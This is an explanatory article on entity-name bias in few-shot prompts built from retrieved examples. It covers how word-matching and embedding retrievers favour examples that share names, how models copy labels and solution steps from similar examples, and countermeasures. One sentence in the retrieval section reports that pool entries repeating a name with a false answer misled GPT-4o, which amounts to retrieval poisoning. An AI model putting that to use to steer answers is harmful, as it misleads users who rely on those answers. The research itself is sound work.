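# Entity-Name Bias in Few-Shot Prompts with Retrieved Examples: How to Detect and Reduce It

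## What entity-name bias is

A model has entity-name bias when its output depends on which names appear in a text, even though the correct answer does not. An entity is a particular person, organisation, place, product or database value. For example, if a sentence says that someone sold a company, the relation between seller and company is the same whoever the seller is. A model that reports a different relation when only the seller's name changes shows the bias. Researchers more often write "entity bias", and they use that term for several related things.

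The bias takes a particular form in systems that search a store of past questions and answers for those most similar to a new question, then give them to a language model along with it. Shared names make two texts more similar, so the system may retrieve an example because its names match, even though its answer is wrong for the new question. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a different question, using forced binary choices to examine social stereotypes attached to personal names.

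### How solved examples reach the prompt

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns probabilities to the text that may follow it. In-context learning is when the model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers learned in training. *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt that lists short sentences, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and ends with an unlabeled sentence for the model to label. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, changes the weights and so requires access to them.

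Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the layout of such a prompt as

q₁ a₁ … q_k a_k q*

where each pair (qᵢ, aᵢ) is an example, consisting of a question and its answer, and q* is the query, the question that still needs one. (Many papers call the examples demonstrations or exemplars.) Early systems used the same examples for every query, either written by hand or picked at random. Later ones added a retriever, a component that ranks a stored collection of solved pairs, the example pool, against each query and returns the best matches.

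Luo and colleagues define the retriever's goal as selecting the examples that maximise the probability of the correct answer. A working system cannot compute that probability for a new query because it does not yet have the correct answer, so it usually selects examples by the similarity between the query and the stored questions instead.

To measure similarity, many retrievers turn each text into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) produced by a neural network that tends to place texts with similar meaning close together. The standard comparison between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

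cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling every entry of u leaves it at 0.96, since only direction counts. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. No single entry stands for "the names" or "the relation", and the score combines everything in the text.

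Top-k selection then takes the k highest-scoring examples, ignoring how much they resemble one another. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) introduced KATE, an early method of this kind, which beat randomly chosen examples by a significant margin on several language tasks. Similarity is therefore often a useful substitute, but it usually means similarity of language. Luo and colleagues note that few studies compare structure, often because a query's structure is hard to extract. Structure here means whatever determines the right answer once names are set aside, such as the relation a sentence states or the steps a calculation needs.

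### A running example

The names and numbers in this example are invented. The task is relation extraction, which means choosing from a fixed list the relation that a sentence states between two entities. The query is "Keller sold her last shares in Ostwind to Brandt", and the system must label the relation between Keller and Ostwind. The correct label is former_owner_of. The system retrieves examples from a pool of four solved ones.

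| Example | Sentence | Label | Names shared with the query | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keller founded Ostwind in 1998 | founder_of | Keller, Ostwind | 0.90 |
| B | Keller runs Ostwind from Bremen | chief_executive_of | Keller, Ostwind | 0.88 |
| C | Osei sold his stake in Lumen to a rival | former_owner_of | none | 0.74 |
| D | Ito bought a tenth of Sato Foods | owner_of | none | 0.60 |

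With k = 2, the retriever returns A and B, which share the query's names but have the wrong label for it. Example C describes the same kind of event as the query and has the right label, but it scores 0.14 below B and is left out of the prompt. Raising k to 3 would include C, but A and B would still be there with the wrong label. The order of the examples may add to the problem. Schoch and Ji describe a common practice of sorting examples by ascending similarity, which puts the closest match directly before the query. Here, the query about Keller's sale would come right after an example in which Keller founded Ostwind, labeled founder_of.

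### Three effects behind one wrong answer

If the system answers founder_of, names could have caused that error in three ways, and one wrong output is not enough to tell which. The system's answer can be written as M(R(q), q), where q is the query, R(q) is the set of examples retrieved for it, and M is the model that reads both. A name in q can affect the answer through the model's weights, through a match between q and the retrieved examples, or through which examples are retrieved.

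**Associations from training.** If a name often appeared in one role in the training data, a model may assign it that role regardless of the text. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether the text made Gates a founder or a visitor. The model answered "founder". When they replaced both names with placeholders and told the model that one could stand for any of three people and the other for any of three companies, it answered "visitor". The prompt contained no solved examples, so neither copying nor retrieval can explain the error.

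The strength of this effect probably depends on how famous the name is. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) contrast a question about Harry Potter and Voldemort, whose enmity appears often in the training data, with the same question about two unknown people called Susie and Alia. They define an entity's susceptibility score as the average amount by which text placed before a question about that entity shifts the model's distribution of answers. In a close study of one model, entities that were more frequent in the training data had lower scores, so the supplied text changed the answers about them less. On that evidence, training associations should matter little for Keller and Ostwind, or for the customers and small suppliers in many private databases.

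A model can get a query wrong by copying the label of an example that contains the same names. Example A pairs Keller and Ostwind with founder_of, and the model repeats that label for a query with the same pair. This can happen even when the names are new to the model, and writing A into a fixed prompt by hand creates the same risk as retrieving it. The broader tendency to repeat the label or steps of the example most like the query is called the copying effect. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes it in reasoning tasks where the example and question share much of their wording.

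**Retrieval by shared names.** The third effect occurs before the model runs. The retriever ranks A and B above C because they contain "Keller" and "Ostwind", which can be seen in the list of returned examples without running the model. This is not always harmful. If the pool had contained "Keller gave up Ostwind in March", labelled former_owner_of, the shared names would have led the retriever to the right example. The model may also label the query correctly despite A and B.

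A retriever can also return a poor match because it gives entities too little weight. *GPT-RE* (2023), a study of relation extraction with retrieved examples, includes a test sentence whose marked pair was "catch" and "scuttle". A retriever that compared whole sentences returned an example that shared the theme of contents and containers, but that theme did not describe the marked pair. Retrievers with more information about the pair found closer matches. The marked words are common nouns, so this is weak evidence about proper names, but it counts against the conclusion that a retriever should ignore entities.

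The three effects can also change together. If "Osei" and "Lumen" replace "Keller" and "Ostwind" in the query, the retriever will probably rank C higher and A lower. If the answer then becomes correct, the improvement could come from the new names in the query or from the change in the retrieved examples. Most published experiments study one of the effects in isolation. None seems to vary the overlap of names between query and example while holding relation, wording and everything else fixed, so the evidence for the full chain is indirect.

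### The history of the term

Researchers worried that a system might answer from names alone before prompting existed. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built about a million reading questions from news articles by deleting an entity from a summary sentence and asking the system to supply it. They saw that a system could complete a headline such as "Could Saccharin help beat X?" without reading the article, because in the *Daily Mail* the missing word is nearly always "cancer". So they replaced every entity with a marker such as "ent212" and reshuffled the markers each time a question was loaded, which left the article as the only source of the answer.

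Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017) took the same precaution in relation extraction. They released TACRED, a dataset of 119,474 labelled sentences, with *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*. They replaced the two entities in each sentence with tokens that gave only their types, such as person or city, partly to stop a model from "overfitting its predictions to specific entities".

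Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, measured how much names contribute. They trained models on TACRED with different parts of the input removed and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 0.683 on full sentences, 0.570 when neutral tokens replaced the entities, and 0.466 when given only the two names. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) found cases where names alone did better than the text without them.

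A high score from names alone does not prove bias, because names carry legitimate information. "JFK International Airport" is evidently an airport, which rules out most relations. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 0.686 when types replaced the names, about the same as with the names themselves, so most of the useful information in the names was their type. Yet without a sentence, types yielded only 0.277, compared with 0.466 for names. Some of that gap must come from cues tied to particular names. For instance, "Washington" occurred in the training data only as a state of residence, and a model given the full text predicted that label for a sentence about a woman born there. In other cases the name is legitimate evidence. A model given types instead of names failed to detect that "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" were two names for one boy. Peng and colleagues also sampled the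 errors that BERT made with the entities hidden but not with the full sentence, and judged that in 31 per cent of them even a human could hardly tell the relation without the names. The definition of entity-name bias therefore covers only cases where the correct answer does not depend on the name.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, gave the term its usual meaning in the field, a spurious correlation between entity names and relations. If training sentences that mention Switzerland mostly concern where someone lives, a model may report residence for a new sentence about Switzerland that doesn't say where anyone lives. "Mary gave birth to Jerry" states a parental relation whatever the two people are called. To test how much a strong model relied on names, they hid the surrounding text and kept the names. For test sentences that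 the model had originally labelled with one of three relations (job title, employer or origin), it gave the same label from names alone more than half the time. This figure measures agreement with the model's earlier answers, whether or not they were right.

The term "entity bias" is still used loosely. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a dataset of travel and booking dialogues in which "cambridge" made up half of all train destinations. Such a skew in the data may or may not produce a skewed model. Du and colleagues remark that studies define the term loosely and mostly examine it in relation extraction, where it is still in use. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) found that scores fell by 30 to 50 per cent when the names were changed, and *Rethinking Relation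 Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) followed with a benchmark built around entity bias.

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) defines entity bias as the change in a model's prediction when only the entity changes and the text already determines the correct label. This is the most useful definition for testing. The paper applies it to politicians, countries and companies across 16 models, using sentence templates in which any entity can fill the gap without changing the correct answer. The study concerns which entities a model favours, but the requirement that the text determine the label also applies directly to Keller and Ostwind.

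### Names as a shortcut

Entity bias is one case of shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in training. When test data come from the same source as the training data, the cows are still on grass, so a model that detects grass scores as well as one that detects cows. Similarly, if the test sentences about a company repeat the relations found in training, a model can score well by relying on the company's name instead of reading the sentence.

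A prompted model can also pick up a shortcut from the examples in its prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that models exploit superficial cues in their prompts, and that larger models were more likely to do so. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) divide shortcuts into "instinctive" ones, which a model brings from training, and "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the prompt. The Bill Gates error comes from an instinctive shortcut, while copying founder_of from example A comes from an acquired one. Song and colleagues attribute acquired shortcuts mainly to skewed examples, and a retriever that favours shared names can produce a skewed set even from a balanced pool. Keller's pool has exactly one example of each label, so the imbalance appears only when the retriever picks two examples.

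## Why retrieval favours examples with the same names

The similarity scores in Keller's table were invented, but there are good reasons to expect a real retriever to rank examples A and B above C. The scoring formula in word-matching search gives rare words the most weight, and names are usually rare. Embedding search has no explicit weight for each word, so the evidence that it relies on names comes from experiments.

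### Rare names in word-matching search

BM25, the standard formula for word-matching search, ranks texts by the words they share with the query. A shared word adds more to the score if few texts in the pool contain it. A common version of this weight, the inverse document frequency, is

idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of examples in the pool and n is the number that contain the word t. The full score of an example d for a query q is

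score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bℓ))

The sum runs over the words that q and d share. f is the number of times t occurs in d, ℓ is the length of d divided by the average length in the pool, and k₁ and b are constants that the operator sets. Because of the fraction, each further repeat of a word adds less to the score, and long texts score lower. If each shared word occurs once in an example of average length, every fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the weights.

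Suppose that Keller's four examples belong to a pool of 10,000, with these invented counts:

| Word | Examples that contain it | Weight (idf) |
|---|---|---|
| Ostwind | 4 | 7.71 |
| Keller | 20 | 6.19 |
| sold | 1,000 | 2.30 |
| to | 4,000 | 0.92 |
| in | 6,000 | 0.51 |

If we ignore differences in length, example A scores 14.41 for "Keller", "Ostwind" and "in", and example B scores 13.90 for the two names alone. Example C scores only 3.73 for "sold", "in" and "to". The word "sold" determines the correct label, but it has less than a third of the weight of "Ostwind".

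This weighting suits document search, because someone who types "Ostwind" probably wants documents about Ostwind. It is less suited to retrieving solved examples, because a word's rarity has little to do with whether it expresses the relation. The size of the effect also depends on the pool. If every example mentions Ostwind, its weight falls almost to zero, but the names of individual customers or suppliers may still be rare.

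BM25 is nevertheless a reasonable choice for some tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, compared ways to choose examples for GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. On a task that turns English requests into shell commands, the model scored 58.8 with examples chosen by BM25 and 52.5 with examples chosen by BERT embeddings. Across five classification tasks, accuracy was nearly the same, at 47.5 per cent with BM25 and 47.9 per cent with BERT embeddings.

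### Names in embedding search

Researchers measure how much names affect an embedding by changing the names in a text and checking how far the embedding moves. In *What is in a name?* (2025), Manchanda and Shivaswamy took short summaries of film plots and made 20 versions of each, replacing the names of people and countries with random alternatives. Although the plot stayed the same, the average cosine similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 embedding models. In a further test on book summaries, they replaced only people's names and drew all the replacements from one country. The averages still ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, so cultural differences between names do not fully explain the effect.

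A similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret alone, because the spread of scores varies between models and the test did not include unrelated plots for comparison. Retrieval depends on how the candidates rank, so Manchanda and Shivaswamy wrote ten sets of three paragraphs: a query, a paraphrase with different names, and a paragraph with the same names but a different meaning. In one set, the query described the Ganga and Yamuna as mighty rivers, the paraphrase described the Yangtze, and the third paragraph was about two sisters called Ganga and Yamuna.

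They measured the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair would score higher than a randomly chosen false match, where 0.5 is chance. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 0.07 and 0.36, so they usually ranked the false match higher. Google's Gemini model scored 0.71. When all three paragraphs in a set had the same names, every model scored at least 0.92. The models could detect the difference in meaning, but a difference in names usually outweighed it. The test used ten sets written for the purpose, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in a real pool, and the paragraphs were not solved examples with labels.

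Names are nouns, and nouns seem to have a large influence on sentence embeddings. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) generated sentences from templates, such as "The cat quickly chases the dog", and fitted a regression to predict the similarity of two sentences from the parts they shared. They compared plain BERT with two sentence transformers, which are models trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The figures below, based on 225,456 sentence pairs, show how many standard deviations similarity rose when two sentences shared a given part.

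| Shared part | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Both nouns, same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |
| Both nouns, roles swapped | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |

In both sentence transformers, a shared subject raised similarity about two to three times as much as a shared verb. Swapping the subject and object had little effect. "The cat chased the dog" was almost as similar to "The dog chased the cat" as to another sentence that kept the nouns in their original places. In relation extraction, that swap can change the answer. "Keller sold Ostwind to Brandt" and "Brandt sold Ostwind to Keller" contain the same names, but the company's former owner is different.

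The experiment used ordinary nouns such as "teacher" and "planet", so it supports the claim about proper names only indirectly. The advantage of nouns over verbs also shrank in longer sentences with three verbs and three objects, where MPNet's coefficients were 0.93 for noun overlap and 0.78 for verb overlap.

Nikolaev and Padó suspect that the training data caused the bias. Sentence transformers learn from material such as Reddit threads and pairs of similar questions, where the same people and things recur while the statements about them vary. In plain BERT, a shared verb counted about as much as a shared subject, which fits this explanation. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) even found that verbs influenced plain BERT's sentence embeddings more than other content words did.

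The preference for nouns may also match what people mean by "related". *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) found that related nouns, including proper names and pronouns, affected people's ratings of how related two sentences were much more than other parts of speech did. An embedding model can therefore be good at finding related texts but poor at finding examples with the right structure.

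Image search shows a similar weakness with relations. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions so that they can be compared. They added one false detail to a short, correct description of an image, which should lower its similarity to the image. CLIP scored the correct description higher than the altered one in 40.2 per cent of cases when the false detail was an object, and in only 27.8 per cent when it was a relation. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

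Retrievers may favour examples with the same names partly because they favour repeated words of any part of speech. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found a moderate to strong correlation between word overlap and cosine similarity in both English and Portuguese. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of passages built from Wikipedia articles with labelled relations, using 250 questions for each test. Retrievers scored a passage higher when it used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" in both, than when one used "US" and the other "United States". Extra mentions of the name also raised the score.

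Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these effects. One passage repeated the name in the question but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer in a sentence surrounded by eight unrelated ones. Eight retrievers, including two that require more computation, ranked the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8.0 per cent of cases. The misleading passage also benefited from being shorter and having the name at the start, both of which had stronger effects than repetition in separate tests. When the two passages were built alike, the better retrievers favoured the one with the answer. The researchers also found that passages with a repeated name and a false answer outranked the correct passage and misled GPT-4o, which suggests that anyone who can add to a pool can influence a system's answers about a chosen name.

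### Retrievers trained to choose examples

The retrievers in those experiments were built for general search or text comparison. Other systems train a retriever to choose useful examples, which might be expected to reduce its reliance on names. Liu and colleagues analysed one such retriever, called EPR. In its training, BM25 first selects candidate examples for a solved question from the pool. A language model then estimates the probability of the correct answer with each candidate in its prompt. The candidate that gives the highest probability becomes a positive case, and the one that gives the lowest becomes a negative case. The retriever, which starts as plain BERT, learns to embed the question close to the positive case and far from the negative one. This training raised average accuracy on the five classification tasks from 47.9 per cent with plain BERT to 55.7 per cent.

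Liu and colleagues compared EPR's embeddings with those from each of BERT's twelve layers to see what kind of similarity EPR had learned. Earlier work had found mostly surface features in the lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. The layers that EPR resembled most varied with the task. For the shell-command task and one test of common sense, EPR appeared closest to the lower layers, and BM25 also did better than plain BERT on these tasks. Training had therefore produced a different mixture of surface and deeper similarity for each task.

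EPR also chose examples whose answers were closer to the correct answer for the query, although it did not have that answer. It had apparently learned to predict something about the answer from the question. For Keller's sale, this would favour example C, which has the right label. But if most sentences about Ostwind in the pool had the same label, the name would help to predict the answer, and training could reward the retriever for relying on it. Whether training strengthens or weakens the influence of names probably depends on the pool, but Liu and colleagues did not measure that influence. Training may also miss useful examples that share few words with the question, because BM25 selects the candidates.

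### Surface likeness in human recall

People have a similar difficulty when they try to recall a relevant past case. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) reviews studies in which surface similarity affected what people could retrieve from memory, even though people prefer analogies based on relations. The psychologist Dedre Gentner calls a match "mere appearance" when the things are alike but the relations between them are not. Example A is roughly such a match for Keller's sale. Example C is closer to what Gentner calls an analogy, in which the relations correspond although the things differ.

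One explanation is that recall depends on how a person stored the case. Someone who remembers the solar system as bodies held together by gravity may not think of it when learning about atoms, but is more likely to if they remember it as small bodies circling a central one, held by some force. Retrievers work differently from people, but the comparison suggests changing what the retriever stores and compares, as structural search does.

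### Measuring name overlap

The name-overlap rate is the share of retrieved examples that contain at least one name from the query. As a first check for a preference for shared names, an operator can calculate this rate over a set of test queries and compare it with the share of all examples in the pool that contain a name from the same query, averaged over the queries.

Suppose that, averaged over 100 test queries, 2 per cent of the pool contains a name from the query. The retriever returns five examples per query, or 500 in all, and 250 of them (50 per cent) contain such a name. That is 25 times as many as the 10 or so that random selection would have returned.

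Both percentages should accompany the ratio, because the largest possible ratio depends on the pool. If 2 per cent of the pool shares the name, the ratio cannot exceed 50, even when every retrieved example shares it. The count should also include variants of a name, since a search for the exact string "New York City" will miss "NYC" and understate the overlap.

A large excess does not prove that the names caused the retrieval, because sentences about the same company often share other words and describe similar events, and either could explain the match. Overlap is also not an error in itself. If 200 of the 250 same-name examples have the label that their query needs, most of them are useful, and masking the names before the search could make the results worse. If only 20 do, most of them have the wrong label, like A and B.

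## Why models copy from examples that resemble the query

Language models contain components that repeat earlier text, and in several kinds of task, researchers have found models reusing the label or steps of an example similar to the query. A model can still label Keller's query correctly with examples A and B in its prompt.

### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes most of its information from those with the highest weights. The current token is said to "attend to" them.

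Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A now occurs again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. Suppose that a text contains "Keller founded" and later reaches "Keller" again, with each word as one token:

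1. At "founded", the first head stores the information that the preceding token was "Keller".
2. At the second "Keller", the second head attends to the position that holds this information, which is "founded".
3. The second head then raises the probability that "founded" is the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, because the heads compare tokens within the prompt and do not depend on word pairs learned in training. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model can therefore copy names that are new to it.

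Their evidence is strongest for small models, which became much worse at using earlier text when the researchers disabled these heads. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational. They also measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which differs from accuracy on a task with solved examples.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the test with solved examples and larger models. They disabled the 1 per cent of heads that behaved most like induction heads, about ten of 1,024 in Llama-3-8B. One task was to decide whether four letters formed a repeating pattern such as X H X H. With ten examples in the prompt, disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 91.3 to 59.7 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same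 layers reduced it only to 85.9 per cent. In a task with ordinary text, recognising subjective sentences, disabling the induction heads removed 63.8 per cent of the advantage that ten examples gave over none, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads.

### From copied tokens to copied labels

Literal token matching does not explain why a model would give Keller's query the label of example A. Suppose each example ends with "Label:" and its label, and the query ends with "Label:". A head that matches only this last token finds a match in every example, so it does not favour founder_of over chief_executive_of. Matching "Keller" raises the probability of "founded", but the query's text is already fixed, so the model does not have to produce that word. The head can favour A's label only if its match also depends on the sentence before the label.

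Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads also perform a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which the tokens only need to be similar. Crosbie and Shutova found support for this in a task with pairs of words. A fruit followed by an animal was labelled "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was labelled "Bar". If the query was "mango shark", the prompt could not contain "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories instead of words. With five examples, disabling 3 per cent of heads, chosen from the induction heads, reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 83.1 to 51.6 per cent. When random heads were disabled instead, accuracy was 78.8 per cent. In one head they examined, the last token before the answer attended mainly to earlier labels, especially the correct one.

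This shows how a head could select a label based on the content of the example that precedes it. But the heads were helping the model classify correctly, and the task excluded examples that share a word with the query. The same mechanism may make a model copy a wrong label because two names match, but this is an inference.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined names more directly in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They gave Qwen3-8B short texts, such as one stating that Einstein is the writer's friend, then asked for the friend's name. Two groups of layers in the second half of the model did almost all the copying. When the researchers stopped the surrounding words from attending to the name, the model gave another form of it almost half the time, such as "George" for "Orwell". Copying a name exactly and identifying who it refers to therefore seem to require different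 computations. The name was the correct answer in every prompt, so the study does not show that a name leads a model to copy a nearby label.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studied how models track which facts belong to whom. When Qwen3-32B processed "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob also held information about Alice as the previous person. The model used this information to answer "Who came after Alice?", much as an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It used only the tokens about Alice to find the name of the tall person.

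They also tested whether models could distinguish two facts about the same person. Many failed on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" followed by a sentence with the roles reversed, although Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were almost always right. Example A and Keller's query are separate sentences, so a model can probably represent both that Keller founded Ostwind and that she sold her shares. If it still answers founder_of, the error more likely comes from how it chooses the label.

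### The copying effect

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) first described the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. Earlier work had found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced a model's accuracy, which suggested that models learn little from the labels. Lyu and colleagues found the same small drop with randomly chosen examples when they tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on three sets of reviews. But when they chose the examples most similar to the query, random labels reduced accuracy substantially. In one case, the query was a review that called a media player "not worth the price", and one of the three examples made the same complaint in similar words. The model labeled the query "great" when that example was labeled "great", and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible".

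When the examples included an exact copy of the query, GPT-J repeated the copy's label 90.8 per cent of the time if the label was right and 73.9 per cent if it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the figures were 94.2 and 81.7 per cent.

The figures for wrong labels are more informative, because a model often gives the right label without copying. With ordinary, correctly labelled examples, GPT-J misclassified about 16 per cent of the same kind of reviews. When the prompt included one example identical to the review being classified but with the wrong label, that rose to 73.9 per cent.

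An exact copy is an extreme case, and the test used one dataset and two models that are now several years old. The scoring method may also have increased the effect. Lyu and colleagues chose the label that made the review most probable, rather than the label that was most probable after the review. When a label appears again, the review that followed it earlier is easy to predict, which is close to the literal repetition that induction heads perform.

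The purpose of Z-ICL was to build examples without any labelled data. It searches a large collection of text for sentences similar to the query and gives them random labels. Many of these labels are wrong, so copying would be particularly harmful. Lyu and colleagues used two countermeasures:

- **Neighbouring sentences.** Z-ICL takes the sentence next to each retrieved one in the source text. The neighbour usually has a similar topic and style but is less similar to the query.
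- **Synonym labels.** The examples have labels such as "good" and "bad", while the model must choose between "great" and "terrible". Repeating a label from the prompt no longer produces a permitted answer.

The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy in per cent. The text collection covered the subject areas of six datasets but not those of the other three.

| Examples in the prompt | Six covered datasets | Three other datasets |
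|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 51.3 |
| Similar sentences, random labels | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| The same with both countermeasures | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Random examples with correct labels | 67.9 | 72.6 |

Synonyms helped most when the examples were the nearest sentences and least when they were neighbours, which suggests that using synonyms and using neighbours partly solve the same problem. Synonyms worked best as labels, but even unrelated words worked better than the original labels. With the usual scoring method, however, the countermeasures reduced GPT-J's accuracy on a dataset of tweets from 32.3 to 20.5 per cent.

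Lyu and colleagues also disabled the attention heads most responsible for copying. Accuracy rose with every method of choosing examples, most of all when the examples were the sentences nearest the query. This result connects attention heads to copied labels more directly than the work on induction heads does, but they did not examine which parts of a sentence triggered the copying.

If the labels are correct, avoiding similar examples can reduce accuracy. *CLL-RetICL* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Z-ICL with KATE, which retrieves the nearest labelled examples, on four classification tasks. KATE's average accuracy across a Gemini, a Llama and a Mistral model was higher on all four. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, KATE scored 72.4 per cent. Z-ICL scored 61.4 per cent, below the 68.1 per cent the models scored with no examples. A label copied from a similar sentence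 is often right, though it is wrong for Keller's query.

### Copying from worked solutions

In mathematics and science, an example often includes a full solution, so a model can copy steps as well as an answer. *From Harm to Help* tested this with five models trained to reason at length before answering. The questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, a retriever selected similar problems from a pool of 114,000. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote most of the solutions in the pool.

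Every model did worse with examples than without them. One example reduced accuracy on AIME by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three reduced it by up to 35 per cent. On GPQA, the losses were 1 to 5 per cent with one example and 4 to 8 per cent with three.

The paper attributes part of the loss to high lexical overlap, which leads a model to treat the new question as if it were the one already solved. In its main illustration, both questions concerned the digits 1 to 8. The example was to find two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The new question was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each summed to 18, which the paper treats as a misapplied step.

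Yet the step is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. They cannot differ by 11, because the total is even. If they differed by 22, the smaller sum would be 7, but four different digits sum to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model may still have copied this step without deriving it, and it may have failed to apply the requirement that the last digit be even.

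In a clearer case, the example ruled out certain adjacent pairs, while the new question asked for chairs to be chosen with no three in a row. Two adjacent chairs were allowed, but the model applied a stricter rule that no two could be adjacent. The paper classifies this as a failure to transfer a strategy, but the case also shows that problems with similar descriptions can need different rules.

These cases do not prove that similarity caused the overall loss, because the study did not compare similar examples with randomly chosen ones. The solutions were also very long, averaging 6,142 tokens for AIME, and their length alone may have distracted the model.

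The paper's first remedy was to let the model reason with the example in the prompt, then remove the example before the model gave its answer. This worked better than ordinary prompting with one example but worse than prompting with no example. In its main remedy, Insight-to-Solve, the model compares the example question with the new one, extracts useful strategies from the example's solution, and then solves the new question without seeing that solution. An optional last stage checks and revises the reasoning. The table gives accuracy on AIME in per cent, with a majority vote over 32 separate attempts for comparison.

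| Model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Insight-to-Solve turned a loss into a gain, but voting did slightly better on AIME. On GPQA, the version with revision beat voting for two of the three models. Some of the improvement probably comes from extra computation, so it doesn't measure how much copying the method prevents.

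In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models either the most similar worked examples for each question, the least similar ones, or a set chosen without regard to similarity. On BANKING77, which involves classifying bank customers' questions, the most similar examples worked better than the least similar. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than either alternative. Their explanation is that similar questions often share a label but may need different solution methods.

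Chung and colleagues also found that reasoning models improved with more examples. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2 per cent with 16 examples to 73.1 per cent with 128. This seems to conflict with *From Harm to Help*, where more examples did more damage. The length of the solutions may explain the difference, as Chung and colleagues fitted 128 examples into at most 131,000 tokens, or at most about 1,000 tokens each.

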